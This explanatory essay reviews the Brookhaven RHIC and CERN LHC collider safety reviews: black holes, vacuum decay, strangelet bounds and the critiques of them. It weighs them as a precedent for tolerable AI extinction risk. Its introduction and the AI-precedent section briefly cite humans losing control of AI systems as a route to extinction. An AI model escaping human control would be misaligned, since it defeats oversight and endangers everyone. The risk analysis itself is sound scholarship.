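# Particle collider safety reviews as a precedent for acceptable AI extinction risk

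## What did people fear a particle collider might do, and why is it compared with AI?

A particle collider accelerates two beams of subatomic particles in opposite directions to nearly the speed of light, then steers them into each other so that physicists can study what comes out. Between 1999 and 2008, Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, New York, and CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, each prepared to start a new collider. Some members of the public feared that the machines might destroy the Earth, and both laboratories asked physicists to review the danger before the experiments began. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now cite those reviews. Some people who build advanced AI systems warn that the technology could lead to human extinction, and scientists have very rarely had to judge a risk of that size in their own work.

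### The two machines

Brookhaven's machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), began colliding particles in the summer of 2000 and shut down permanently on 6 February 2026, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *A Smashing Success* (2026). It mainly collided gold nuclei, each of which contains 79 protons and 118 neutrons. Each proton or neutron consists of three smaller particles called quarks, which gluons hold together. RHIC was built to make quark-gluon plasma, the hot matter that should form when two gold nuclei collide head-on at the collider's energies and their quarks and gluons come loose. This plasma last filled the universe a few millionths of a second after the Big Bang.

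In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the Brookhaven review, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues granted that the total energy of a gold-gold collision would exceed that of any existing accelerator. They argued that danger depends on how concentrated the energy is, since judging by total energy would make hitting a baseball far more dangerous than a gold-gold collision. Older accelerators had already collided individual particles at higher energies than RHIC's quarks would reach. The new features were the number of quarks colliding at once, in the hundreds, and the volume over which the energy density would be high.

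CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) was also a step up in energy. It runs in a circular tunnel 17 miles around and mostly collides protons. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) gave the design energy as 7 trillion electronvolts per proton, more than 7,000 times the energy in the proton's mass. The LHC sometimes collides lead nuclei instead, at a design energy per proton or neutron about 28 times RHIC's. These energies are tiny by everyday standards. One proton collision releases about as much energy as two mosquitoes flying into each other.

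### The three feared disasters

The best-known fear was of a black hole, an object so dense that not even light escapes its gravity. A collision might squeeze enough energy into a small enough space to form a microscopic one. If it then came to rest inside the Earth, it might pull in the matter around it until it had consumed the planet. Under Einstein's theory of gravity, neither machine comes close to the density required. The worry was more plausible at the LHC because, in some speculative theories with extra dimensions of space, gravity could become strong at the very short distances the LHC explores. The same theories predict that such black holes would fall apart at once, and CERN's physicists later analysed what would happen if they did not.

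Another fear was vacuum decay. Physicists think of empty space as a medium that can exist in different states, roughly as water can be liquid or ice. Its present state may not have the lowest possible energy. If so, a violent enough disturbance could create a small bubble of a lower-energy state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy whatever it reached, first the Earth and then potentially the rest of the universe. There would be no warning, since no signal could outrun the bubble. Piet Hut and Martin Rees examined this possibility in 1983, when RHIC was only a proposal.

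The third fear concerned a form of matter that nobody has observed. Protons and neutrons contain only two types of quark, called up and down. A third type, the strange quark, is heavier, and the known particles that contain it decay within about a billionth of a second. In 1984 the physicist Edward Witten suggested that matter with a large share of strange quarks might still have less energy than ordinary nuclei, and so be more stable. Ordinary nuclei would not turn into this matter on their own, because many of their quarks would have to change type at once, but an existing small lump of it, called a "strangelet", could behave differently.

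Jaffe and colleagues worked out what would happen if a collision produced a negatively charged strangelet that lived long enough to come to rest. It would attract a positively charged nucleus, absorb some of its protons and neutrons, and release energy. The larger strangelet would now be positive, but it would capture electrons until it became negative again and could attract another nucleus. Jaffe and colleagues knew of no absolute barrier to this growth, which could continue until all the available material had become strange matter. A positively charged strangelet, which theorists think is far more likely, would be harmless because electrons would settle around it as they do around any nucleus, and it would repel nearby nuclei. The Brookhaven reviewers gave strangelets most of their attention because this danger is specific to collisions of heavy nuclei, whereas black holes and vacuum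 decay come up whenever an accelerator reaches a new energy.

### How the alarm arose

Physicists had privately considered a similar danger earlier, in the 1970s, when some of them wondered whether the Bevalac, an accelerator at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, might create a super-dense form of nuclear matter that would absorb its surroundings. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (Kapusta, 2008) recounts that a committee met for a day and a half in January 1978, some three years after the first experiments with light nuclei, and agreed unanimously that the machine would not create such matter. The committee's one-page report of 1979 never circulated widely. When Kapusta later asked the laboratory's management for a copy, they found no record of it.

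RHIC's case was public from the start. *Scientific American* described the coming experiments in March 1999, and in its July issue printed letters from two worried readers. One of them, Walter Wagner, asked whether the collider was certain to fall short of the energy needed for a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that black holes at RHIC were an "incredible" scenario. Strangelets he called "a speculative but quite respectable possibility", though he added that a doomsday from them was not plausible. On 18 July the *Sunday Times* of London ran the story under the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". It quoted a physicist, John Nelson, to the effect that a disaster was astonishingly unlikely but that he could not prove it. (Kapusta repeated the line in an after-dinner talk on a Danube cruise boat in 2005, and a voice from near the bow shouted that he was John Nelson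 and that the paper had misquoted him.)

The laboratory's staff bulletin (*First RHIC End-of-Run Party*, 1999) describes telephones ringing around the clock. On 19 July Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, declared that there was "no chance" of a disaster. He was also assembling a committee of four outside physicists, including Wilczek, to set out the arguments in a single document. According to the bulletin, he had started after the *Scientific American* letters but before the newspaper story. The laboratory posted the committee's report on its website on 6 October 1999. Physics Today's *Experts Dismiss Doomsday Scenarios for RHIC* (2000) reported its conclusion that the disaster mechanisms were "firmly excluded by existing empirical evidence, compelling theoretical arguments, or both". The first collisions took place in the summer of 2000.

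CERN began its safety review earlier relative to its own machine's start. Its LHC Safety Study Group published a 14-page report, *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* (2003), five years before the LHC was ready, and found no basis for any conceivable threat. In 2008, as the start approached and theorists were writing a good deal about microscopic black holes, CERN's management commissioned a second group to update the work with data from RHIC. The second group's report, the CERN review by Ellis and colleagues, confirmed the first. Public fear had grown so much by then that some of the scientists were receiving threatening e-mails, as The New York Sun's *Scientists Get Death Threats Over Big Bang Experiment* reported in the days before the switch-on. The LHC circulated its first beams on 10 September 2008. In 2011, according to CERN's *Safety of the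 LHC*, an analysis of the first collisions of heavy nuclei there confirmed the main ingredients of the strangelet argument.

### Bounds, estimates and expected deaths

Arguments about these reviews depend on a few ideas from the study of risk, the first of which is the difference between an estimate and an upper bound. Suppose an inspector checks 1,000 bolts from a factory and finds none faulty. She can say with 95% confidence that at most about 3 bolts in 1,000 are faulty. That figure is an upper bound on the fault rate, not an estimate of it, and the true rate may well be zero. The bound also depends on how many bolts she checked. If she had checked a million and found none faulty, it would have been a thousand times lower, even though nothing at the factory had changed.

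Physicists might show that an imaginary collider has at most a one in a million (10⁻⁶) probability of destroying the Earth during a ten-year run. Extinction risk is the probability that a given activity ends humanity, so this figure is a bound on the extinction risk of the whole project. Spread evenly over ten years, it is one in ten million per year. Both numbers describe the same machine, so comparing the project total with a yearly limit would introduce a tenfold error. The Brookhaven review gives its figures for the whole project, assumed to be ten years and about 200 billion gold-gold collisions.

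Spreading the risk evenly is a bookkeeping convention, and it is slightly misleading. Kapusta compares the collider with a lottery, which somebody eventually wins if people keep buying tickets. But a collider whose risk is at most one in several million may never cause a disaster, however long it runs, because most of the doubt is about whether the laws of nature allow one at all.

Expected deaths are the probability of a disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill. With 8 billion people alive, the imaginary collider's bound of one in a million allows up to 8,000 expected deaths over the project, or 800 a year. This figure is used to compare a tiny chance of an enormous loss with ordinary hazards. It isn't a forecast, because either everyone would die or no one would. Expressing a small probability this way can make it look larger. Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist who criticised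 the early collider assessments in 2000, still makes this point in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026). He notes that a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁵ on the probability of destroying the Earth allows about 100,000 expected deaths among people now alive, or very roughly 10¹³ if one also counts the future people who would never live.

Whether a risk is acceptable depends on the decision-maker's risk tolerance, which is the highest probability of a given harm they are prepared to accept. Suppose the tolerance for the imaginary collider is one in a billion. The physicists' upper bound of one in a million then shows neither that the machine is safe enough nor that it is too dangerous, since the true risk may be far below the bound. Settling the question would take either an upper bound below one in a billion or a lower bound above it. Physicists can tighten the bound, but someone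 still has to choose the tolerance. The Brookhaven reviewers said they would not try to decide what upper limit was acceptable, or weigh the probability of a disaster against its severity.

### Why the episode comes up in debates about AI

In late 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for cases in which scientists had asked whether their own work might end the world. *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* lists five: the first atomic bomb, genetic engineering in the 1970s, the RHIC particle collider, the sending of messages to possible extraterrestrials, and AI itself. The bomb's designers calculated in secret whether it might ignite the atmosphere, while the biologists lacked the theory to calculate much. The RHIC case is one of the few in which scientists published a quantitative safety argument before they went ahead, so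 outsiders could read it and object.

AI risk also has a similar structure to collider risk. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) is mostly about the danger that humans lose control of AI systems, which could lead to human extinction. The paper separates the likelihood of a harm from its severity and argues, by the same reasoning that underlies expected deaths, that an improbable event can be just as worrying as a probable one if it is bad enough.

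A precedent of this kind can be used in two ways, both of which involve a reference class, the set of past cases against which someone judges a new one. The first is to estimate a risk, as when an insurer looks up the accident record of drivers of the same age. The collider reviewers did this with cosmic rays, particles from space that have been striking planets and stars for billions of years in collisions like those in the machine. The colliders' own record cannot be used to estimate the risk from AI. RHIC ran for a quarter of a century without harming anyone outside it, but that is no evidence about whether an AI system would escape human control.

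A precedent can also set a limit on acceptable risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) describes how the risk tolerances set for nuclear energy became a precedent for judging later safety-critical systems, and argues that society has not accepted any such tolerance for AI. The old and new dangers don't have to work the same way for the same limit to apply. A dam and a reactor fail differently, but a government may require the same margin of safety from both if a failure of either would kill as many people. So it makes sense, at least on its face, to ask what chance of ending the world people were willing to accept from a collider, and to hold AI to the same limit.

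The highest risk people would have accepted is hard to infer from the record. AI Impacts reports that scientists at CERN considered a risk of two in a hundred million acceptable for RHIC. That figure is an upper bound that three physicists calculated in 1999 and described as safe. Accepting a bound that low doesn't show how high a risk someone would refuse. Explicit limits are rare. AI Impacts gives one from the atomic bomb project, where Arthur Compton reportedly settled on about three in a million. Kent proposed far stricter limits for colliders, at 10⁻¹⁵ per year or below. It is still unclear whether the collider cases are a suitable precedent for AI and, if so, what probability of human extinction they would allow.

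## How did the Brookhaven review conclude that its collider was safe?

The Brookhaven reviewers argued from theory that RHIC could not cause any of the feared disasters. They also used the cosmic-ray argument that similar collisions have occurred in nature for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. They covered black holes and vacuum decay in only a few pages. Strangelets were harder to assess because the theory was less settled and because natural collisions differ from RHIC's in ways that affect whether a strangelet would survive.

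### Black holes and vacuum decay

To rule out black holes, Jaffe and colleagues calculated how strong gravity could become in a gold-gold collision, on a scale where a black hole forms at 1. They got only 10⁻²², even though they deliberately overestimated gravity's strength by assuming that all the energy of the collision ended up in a region far smaller than a proton.

Theory alone could not settle vacuum decay so firmly, because physicists knew less about how forces behave at high energies. The reviewers turned to a count that Hut and Rees had made in 1983. Since a bubble of lower-energy vacuum would spread at the speed of light, we would not exist if a collision had created one anywhere close enough for its light to have reached us by now. Hut and Rees estimated how many cosmic-ray collisions had taken place within that region over the history of the universe. In the reviewers' updated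 version, about 10⁴⁷ of them were collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC's energy or above. RHIC would make about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so the upper bound on the probability that it would trigger vacuum decay is

2 × 10¹¹ ÷ 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

Nuclei as heavy as gold are about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays, and a gold-gold collision needs two of them. Counting only those collisions therefore weakens the bound by a factor of 10¹⁰, to 2 × 10⁻²⁶. The argument relies on our survival as evidence, although we could not have observed anything else.

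### What a strangelet disaster would require

Jaffe and colleagues listed four conditions that would all have to hold for a strangelet disaster to happen. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, without the pressure that might hold it together inside a neutron star. Small lumps of it would have to last at least 10⁻⁷ seconds, long enough to fly out of the collision and come to rest. The lumps would have to settle at a negative charge. Collisions of heavy nuclei would have to be able to make them. The reviewers thought each condition unlikely based on quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of the force that binds quarks.

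The reviewers came closest to granting that strange matter might be stable in bulk. In their calculations, the force between quarks tended on average to push strange matter apart, and the matter held together only if they set one quantity in the model lower than physicists usually favour. They judged stability "unlikely, but not impossible". A strangelet with the mass of about 100 protons might carry the charge of a nitrogen nucleus, in which case it would behave chemically like nitrogen but weigh about seven times as much. Physicists had also searched ordinary matter for such overweight atoms and found none.

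Even if large amounts of strange matter were stable, small lumps probably would not be. Surface energy makes a lump less stable, and a small lump has a lot of surface for its volume. The reviewers thought strangelets unlikely to be stable below a mass of about 10 to 30 protons. The chance of making a strangelet also falls steeply as its mass rises. If RHIC made a strangelet, it would therefore most likely be a small one, the kind least likely to last.

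A strangelet's charge depends on its mix of quarks. An up quark has a charge of +⅔, while down and strange quarks each have −⅓, so equal numbers of the three cancel out. Strange quarks are heavier and require more energy, so strange matter should contain fewer of them and have a positive charge. In theory, a stronger force between quarks could make the charge negative, but it would also tend to break the strange matter apart.

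The reviewers put most weight on how hard it would be to make a strangelet at all. A collision at RHIC heats matter to more than a trillion degrees, where particles carry roughly ten times the energy that would hold a strangelet together. The reviewers compared this to making an ice cube in a furnace. A negative strangelet would be especially hard to make because it needs so many strange quarks. Their representative dangerous strangelet had a charge of −1 and contained 60 quarks, the same number as 20 protons and neutrons combined. For it to have that charge, 22 of the 60 quarks must be strange.

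They estimated the odds from coalescence, the process in which particles that leave a collision close together stick and form a nucleus. Experiments at the Alternating Gradient Synchrotron (AGS), an older and less powerful accelerator at Brookhaven, had shown that each added proton or neutron makes the product about 50 times rarer. The reviewers assumed that each strange quark makes it another five times rarer. Nearly every collision produces a deuteron, a nucleus of two particles, so the strangelet needs the equivalent of 18 more, plus its 22 strange quarks:

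0.02¹⁸ × 0.2²² ≈ 10⁻⁴⁶ per collision.

Over RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions, this comes to about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. Unlike the vacuum-decay figure, this estimate is a prediction from a model. Within the model, it errs on the high side because it assumes that the strangelet can exist and that a suitable clump of particles always becomes one. The AGS data also suggested that strange quarks might be much harder to add than the reviewers assumed.

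The estimate is useful only if strangelets form by coalescence or something like it. Some theorists had proposed another process, distillation, in which a quark-gluon plasma cools slowly from its surface, gives off mainly particles containing strange antiquarks, and leaves a lump rich in strange quarks. Distillation would need a plasma with many more quarks than antiquarks. Data from CERN suggested that the hot matter expands rapidly instead of evaporating, and the reviewers expected the excess of quarks at RHIC to be small. They admitted that strangelet production was so unlikely that a reasonable model of it was hard to build.

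### What the Moon's survival shows

The cosmic-ray argument depends less on such models. Cosmic rays hitting the Earth mostly strike light nuclei in the air, but the Moon has no atmosphere and its surface contains plenty of iron. Iron is also fairly common among cosmic rays. If iron-iron collisions could produce a dangerous strangelet, one of them might have converted the Moon into strange matter long ago.

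Jaffe and colleagues calculated that about 5 × 10¹² iron nuclei with at least the energy of the AGS beam strike the Moon every second. The iron content of soil varied across six Apollo landing sites, so they used roughly the lowest reading, which put iron at about 1.2% of the nuclei on the surface. That gives 6 × 10¹⁰ iron-iron collisions per second, or about 10²⁸ over the Moon's five billion years.

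Not all of these collisions count, because a strangelet made on the Moon might not survive. At RHIC two beams meet head-on at equal speeds, so some of the debris is nearly at rest. On the Moon a fast nucleus hits a stationary one and most of the debris flies onward. A fast strangelet would probably smash into other nuclei and break up before it could stop and start to grow. The reviewers tried four versions of how strangelet speeds might be distributed. In the least favourable, a strangelet on the Moon was about 3 × 10⁻⁶ times as likely to survive as one at RHIC. They rounded this down to 10⁻⁶, which left the equivalent of 10²² collisions. Since the Moon is still there, the bound on a strangelet disaster over RHIC's life is

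2 × 10¹¹ ÷ (10²⁸ × 10⁻⁶) = 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

The reviewers labelled this Case I. It uses iron in place of gold and the AGS's energy in place of RHIC's. They defended both substitutions because they considered iron a reasonable heavy nucleus and thought strangelets more likely to form at lower energies. A more cautious reader might insist on a closer match to RHIC, but there are fewer natural collisions that meet that standard. A cosmic ray hitting a stationary target needs 2,000 times more energy to match RHIC than to match the AGS, and iron nuclei with that much energy are about 500,000 times rarer. Replacing cosmic-ray iron with "gold", by which the reviewers meant any nucleus with more than 70 protons, cuts the number by a factor of 100,000.

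| Case | Cosmic ray striking lunar iron | Energy matched | Collisions in five billion years | Bound over RHIC's life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Iron | AGS | 10²⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| III | "Gold" | AGS | 10²³ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| II | Iron | RHIC | 2 × 10²² | 10⁻⁵ |
| IV | "Gold" | RHIC | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 1 (no bound) |

In Case IV, the survival factor leaves the equivalent of 2 × 10¹¹ lunar collisions, exactly as many as RHIC would make. The upper bound on the probability is therefore 1, which rules nothing out. Even this bound relies on gold striking iron, because the Moon has too little gold for gold-gold collisions to give a useful bound.

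The speed of the strangelets matters as much as the type of nucleus. If collisions produced strangelets only at the midpoint between the two nuclei's speeds, those made at RHIC would be almost at rest and would survive, while those made on the Moon would be moving at nearly the speed of light and almost none would survive. The Moon's survival would then be no evidence that RHIC was safe, whichever case one used. The Brookhaven reviewers thought this pattern of production bizarre and contrary to what experiments had shown about other particles.

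### What the stars show

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, looked for a natural exception to this pattern. They found one in deep space, where two cosmic rays with nearly equal energies occasionally collide head-on, as the beams do at RHIC. A strangelet from such a collision could be moving slowly from the start. They estimated that it would survive collisions with hydrogen if it travelled at less than a tenth of the speed of light, and that it would come to rest within about five million years. Eventually it would be part of a gas cloud that collapsed into a star, and it would then convert the star to strange matter, releasing at least as much energy as a supernova.

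Dar and colleagues derived their bound from supernova counts. Let *p* be the probability that a single gold-gold collision at RHIC produces a slow, dangerous strangelet. They counted only collisions between very heavy nuclei at RHIC's energy or above, and calculated that ten billion years of them would leave about 10⁻⁴¹*p* strangelets in each cubic centimetre of the galaxy. A star like the Sun forms from about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres of gas, so it would contain 10¹⁶*p* strangelets on average. A typical galaxy has about 25 billion stars, so over ten billion years strangelets would destroy about 2.5 × 10¹⁶*p* stars per year in each galaxy.

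Astronomers see no more than about five supernovae per thousand years in such a galaxy. Dar and colleagues reasoned that astronomers would have noticed if an unknown process were adding half as many again, so the rate of strangelet explosions must be below 2.5 × 10⁻³ per year. This gives

*p* < 2.5 × 10⁻³ ÷ (2.5 × 10¹⁶) = 10⁻¹⁹.

Multiplying the per-collision bound by RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions over ten years gives a total bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸, or two in a hundred million. Stars might convert too slowly to explode, but then many of them would be glowing at once, and the extra light gives a similar bound. That bound weakens a hundredfold, to 2 × 10⁻⁶, only under the most pessimistic assumptions about slow conversion.

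Jaffe and colleagues thought this calculation too cautious. If iron can substitute for gold and lower-energy collisions count, as in their Case I, the supernova bound falls below 10⁻²¹. The same calculation gives a weaker bound for a more powerful machine. Dar and colleagues found that if strangelets formed only at the LHC's energy or above, the safety margin would be about 53,000 times smaller. For a ten-year run with a similar number of collisions, the bound would then be roughly one in a thousand. They advised finding a better argument before the LHC's heavy-nucleus experiments began.

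### The assumptions that defeat the bounds

The supernova argument assumes that a strangelet lasts long enough to end up in a star. Kent and Walter Wagner, the *Scientific American* letter-writer, both wrote to the Brookhaven reviewers about strangelets that decay. A strangelet that lived for one second would have plenty of time to stop in the material around RHIC and begin absorbing nuclei, but if it were made in space, it would decay millions of years before a star could form around it. Such strangelets could therefore exist without causing any supernovae.

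Jaffe and colleagues replied that strangelets which decay by shedding protons or neutrons should do so within about 10⁻⁷ seconds, and usually much sooner. They considered the scenario contrived but conceded that it undermined the supernova bound. The scenario does not affect the lunar bound, because a strangelet would stop in the Moon about as quickly as in the Earth. But if strangelets are also produced only at the midpoint speed, the lunar bound fails as well, and no bound in either paper rules them out. The reviewers acknowledged that under worst-case assumptions there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the probability of a dangerous strangelet.

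Kent (2000), playing devil's advocate in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found several more gaps. If only gold-gold collisions produced dangerous strangelets in significant numbers, the lunar bounds would fail even without the odd pattern of speeds. The supernova bound depends on the cube of the speed at which strangelets break up. If they broke up at 1% of the speed of light instead of 10%, the bound would be a thousand times weaker, at 2 × 10⁻⁵. Strangelets in space would meet mostly hydrogen, which might turn them into something harmless even though heavier nuclei on Earth would not. Repeated decays might also accelerate them back to speeds at which they break apart.

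Kent did not claim that any of this was likely, but he objected that a bound is only as reliable as its assumptions. To rely on a bound of 2 × 10⁻¹¹, one would need to be almost that sure that iron collisions are a fair guide to gold ones, and neither group had argued for anything like that confidence. Dar and colleagues had pointed out that someone can always invent a hypothesis to defeat such an argument. Their example was a strangelet that stops growing just before it reaches the mass of the Earth. It could sit unnoticed inside every star, but the constants of nature would have to be tuned to about one part in 10⁴⁹ for it to exist. A short-lived strangelet requires much less of a coincidence, so it is the more serious objection.

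### A 37% chance that the Moon survives

The lunar bounds are weaker than they look even if all their assumptions hold, as Kent explained in a note added in 2015 to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003). The reviewers set each bound at the risk for which the Moon should have produced, on average, one surviving dangerous strangelet in its lifetime. When rare, independent events happen once on average, the probability that none happens is e⁻¹, or about 37%. So if the risk from RHIC were equal to the bound, the Moon would still have had about a 37% chance of surviving, which makes its survival poor evidence against a risk of that size.

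Excluding a risk with 95% confidence requires an expected number of about three strangelets, by the same arithmetic as for the inspector's bolts. By that standard, each lunar bound should be three times higher, or about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ for Case I and 3 × 10⁻⁵ for Case II. Kent thought this difference did not matter because the uncertainties in the assumptions were much larger.

He also suspected that a misunderstanding of the same statistics had misled the reviewers. In the first version of their report the bounds were ten times weaker, so the Case II bound was 10⁻⁴, and they still described it as comfortable. If RHIC were almost certain to cause a disaster, then by the Case II calculation the Moon should have produced about 10,000 dangerous strangelets, and its chance of surviving would have been e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or effectively zero. If the probability of disaster at RHIC is instead one in 10,000, the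 expected number on the Moon falls to one and its chance of surviving rises to 37%. The Moon's survival is therefore overwhelming evidence against a near-certain disaster, which makes the safety margin seem enormous, but it is hardly any evidence against a probability of one in 10,000.

### Why the reviewers relied on theory

In the revised report, Jaffe and colleagues stressed that the cosmic-ray bounds were not central to their case, because they believed the four conditions excluded a disaster even without the evidence from the Moon and the stars. The assumptions that remove a bound also do not make a disaster more likely. If strangelets emerge only at the midpoint speed, the Moon's survival is no longer evidence that they are harmless, but a disaster would still require strange matter to be stable, settle at a negative charge and somehow condense in the heat of a collision. The reviewers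 added that no bound is possible if critics may assume arbitrarily bad physics.

This reply is correct but incomplete. Losing a bound removes evidence for safety without changing the actual risk. But the reviewers had offered the cosmic-ray argument partly because they could not calculate perfectly with QCD, and without the bounds the whole case depends on those calculations. They argued that theory can be trusted when it leaves a margin of many orders of magnitude, and that several independent arguments would all have to be wrong at once. They did not estimate the probability that all of them are wrong, and the figure of 2 × 10⁻³⁵ is not such an estimate because it assumes that the coalescence model is right.

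Kent noted that theory and observation might be convincing together even if neither is enough alone, but he warned against treating them as independent. The cosmic-ray bounds depend on assumptions about how strangelets form and break up, and those could also be wrong if theorists were badly wrong about strange matter.

### What experiments have found since

RHIC has since tested some of the assumptions. In 2004 its STAR experiment looked for strangelets in 61 million of the most direct gold-gold collisions. Abelev, Aggarwal and colleagues explained in *Strangelet Search at the BNL Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider* that a strangelet would have so little charge for its mass that magnets would barely bend its path. It would fly almost straight into a detector 18 metres away and leave a narrower trace than a cluster of neutrons. They found no candidates. With 90% confidence, fewer than about 7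 in a million such collisions produce a strangelet of about 30 proton masses, and fewer than 1 in 2 million produce one of about 100 proton masses.

These limits are far too weak to show directly that RHIC was safe. The STAR team had selected the most direct 4% of collisions, and RHIC's planned 2 × 10¹¹ collisions would include about 8 billion of those. Even the stricter limit would allow about 3,600 strangelets. The limits also depend heavily on how fast strangelets emerge, an uncertainty that also affects the lunar bounds. At the AGS, *Search for Charged Strange Quark Matter* had already reported a tighter limit, about 3 in 100 million direct gold-lead collisions, though only for strangelets that lived at least 50 billionths of a second. STAR could detect strangelets with lifetimes a few hundred times shorter. That helps physicists find out whether strangelets exist, but any that short-lived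 would decay before they could do harm.

RHIC's measurements of ordinary particles have strengthened the safety argument more. Ellis and colleagues reported in the CERN review that RHIC had collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size. The proportions of particles produced fitted the same furnace model as those from gold, which supports using iron as a substitute. The speeds of all the observed particles were spread at least as broadly as the Brookhaven reviewers had assumed for strangelets, which makes it less plausible that strangelets alone would emerge only at the midpoint. The plasma also flew apart within about 10⁻²³ seconds, much too fast for distillation, and CERN's physicists stopped considering that mechanism possible at the LHC. Two of the assumptions that Kent had questioned are now supported by measurements, although applying these to strangelets is still an inference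 from known particles to a hypothetical one.

The new data were especially useful for the LHC, where the supernova bound was weak. Ellis and colleagues used the furnace model to calculate how often the hot matter in a lead-lead collision would form an ordinary nucleus of ten protons and neutrons. Each additional proton or neutron makes a nucleus about 300 times rarer. They put the probability of producing a single such nucleus in this way at about 10⁻¹³ over a ten-year programme with about 10¹⁰ suitable collisions. A strangelet of the same size should be rarer still, since it would also need strange quarks. They also expected strangelets to be less likely at the LHC than at RHIC, because LHC collisions spread the protons and neutrons of the original nuclei over a larger volume.

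Direct searches cannot settle whether strangelets exist. In *CASTOR* (2002), physicists planning an LHC detector pointed out that earlier accelerator searches could find only strangelets that lived long enough and emerged at speeds the searches covered. *CMS (LHC) Measurements and Unusual Cosmic Ray Events* (2010) described a plan to use the detector to search for strangelets in lead-lead collisions, and cited a calculation that about 30% of the strangelets would fly into its range. In 2011, the strangelet argument passed a test against the LHC's first heavy-nucleus collisions. Ellis and colleagues had expected about a thousand collisions to be enough for this test.

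## How did CERN answer the fear of microscopic black holes?

The main fear about the LHC's proton collisions was of microscopic black holes rather than strangelets. CERN's physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate almost at once, but nobody had observed a black hole evaporating. Giddings and Mangano therefore worked out what would happen if one did not evaporate, in *Astrophysical Implications of Hypothetical Stable TeV-Scale Black Holes* (2008), and the CERN review relied on their results.

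### Why extra dimensions made black holes thinkable

Gravity between two colliding particles becomes strong only at the Planck energy, which in ordinary theory is about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ trillion electronvolts (TeV). CERN designed the LHC to collide protons at a total of 14 TeV, more than a hundred trillion times less, so under Einstein's theory it has no chance of making a black hole.

In the late 1990s some theorists proposed that gravity seems weak only because it spreads into extra dimensions of space that the other forces do not enter. These dimensions would be curled up too small to notice. At ordinary distances, halving the distance between two objects makes the gravity between them four times stronger. If there were two extra dimensions, halving it would make gravity 16 times stronger at distances shorter than the width of those dimensions. The Planck energy could then be as low as 1 TeV,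 within the LHC's reach.

The width extra dimensions would need for a collider to produce black holes depends on how many there are. Giddings and Mangano calculated that two would have to be about half a millimetre wide and three would have to be less than four nanometres wide, while four or more would be narrower than an atom. A single extra dimension would have to be so wide that astronomers would have noticed it, unless space were strongly curved in a particular way.

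### Counting nature's collisions

CERN's first answer was that nature had already done the experiment. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so most of its energy goes into driving the debris forward. To match an LHC proton collision it needs about 10¹⁷ electronvolts. Ellis and colleagues put the flux of cosmic rays at or above this energy at about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ per square centimetre per second. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres and its age is about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds, so the total number of hits is

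5 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 5 × 10¹⁸ × 1.4 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 3 × 10²².

CERN expected about 10¹⁷ proton collisions in each of the LHC's two largest detectors over their planned lives. Cosmic rays energetic enough to match LHC collisions have already produced the equivalent of more than a hundred thousand LHC programmes on the Earth, but at a much lower rate. About 250,000 of them reach the Earth each second, whereas a billion collisions occur each second in each detector at full intensity.

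The Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, which brings its total to about a billion programmes. There are about 10¹¹ stars in the Milky Way and about 10¹¹ similar galaxies in the visible universe, so the count for all of them is

10⁹ × 10¹¹ × 10¹¹ = 10³¹.

The count would be lower if most of these cosmic rays were heavy nuclei, because a nucleus divides its energy among its protons and neutrons. Giddings and Mangano estimate that if the cosmic rays were all iron nuclei, they would still produce about 2 × 10²⁰ sufficiently energetic collisions on the Earth, as many as around a thousand LHC programmes.

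The Brookhaven review's method would turn such counts into upper bounds. A hundred thousand harmless programmes imply a bound of about 10⁻⁵ on the probability of disaster over the LHC's life, and 10³¹ imply about 10⁻³¹. Ellis and colleagues gave no such figure for black holes and concluded only that they presented "no conceivable danger". Either bound would hold only if natural collisions were at least as dangerous as those in the collider.

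### Why a natural black hole might not stay

The comparison with cosmic rays is sound for some imagined hazards. The CERN review also considered magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles with a single magnetic pole, which in some theories could break up protons. The Earth would stop any monopoles produced by cosmic rays because their magnetic charge would be so large. Since the Earth has survived, either cosmic rays do not make monopoles or the ones they make do no harm.

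A black hole made by a cosmic ray might move too fast for the Earth to stop it, whereas the LHC's head-on collisions could make slow ones. By Giddings and Mangano's formula, a black hole with a mass equivalent to 14 TeV would leave a cosmic-ray collision within about one part in a hundred million of the speed of light. APS Physics describes an uncharged black hole as "slippery" because it would be about a thousandth of the size of an atomic nucleus. A fast one would cross the Earth with only a few glancing collisions, while a slow one from the LHC might lodge inside.

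Most black holes made at the LHC would also escape the Earth. When two protons collide, the quarks that hit each other rarely have equal energies, so the black hole would usually move faster than the 11 kilometres per second needed to escape. But a small fraction would be slow enough to stay.

Dar and colleagues had avoided this problem for strangelets by considering head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space, but their approach does not easily apply to black holes. Giddings and Mangano pointed out that neutral black holes made in such collisions would escape from the galaxy, because gas, stars and magnetic fields would not stop them.

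### Evaporation and electric charge

In the 1970s Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes lose mass by giving off radiation. Smaller ones lose it faster, and one made at the LHC should last about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Hawking's original calculation used known physics at frequencies where it may not apply, but Giddings and Mangano noted that later derivations avoid this step and reach the same result.

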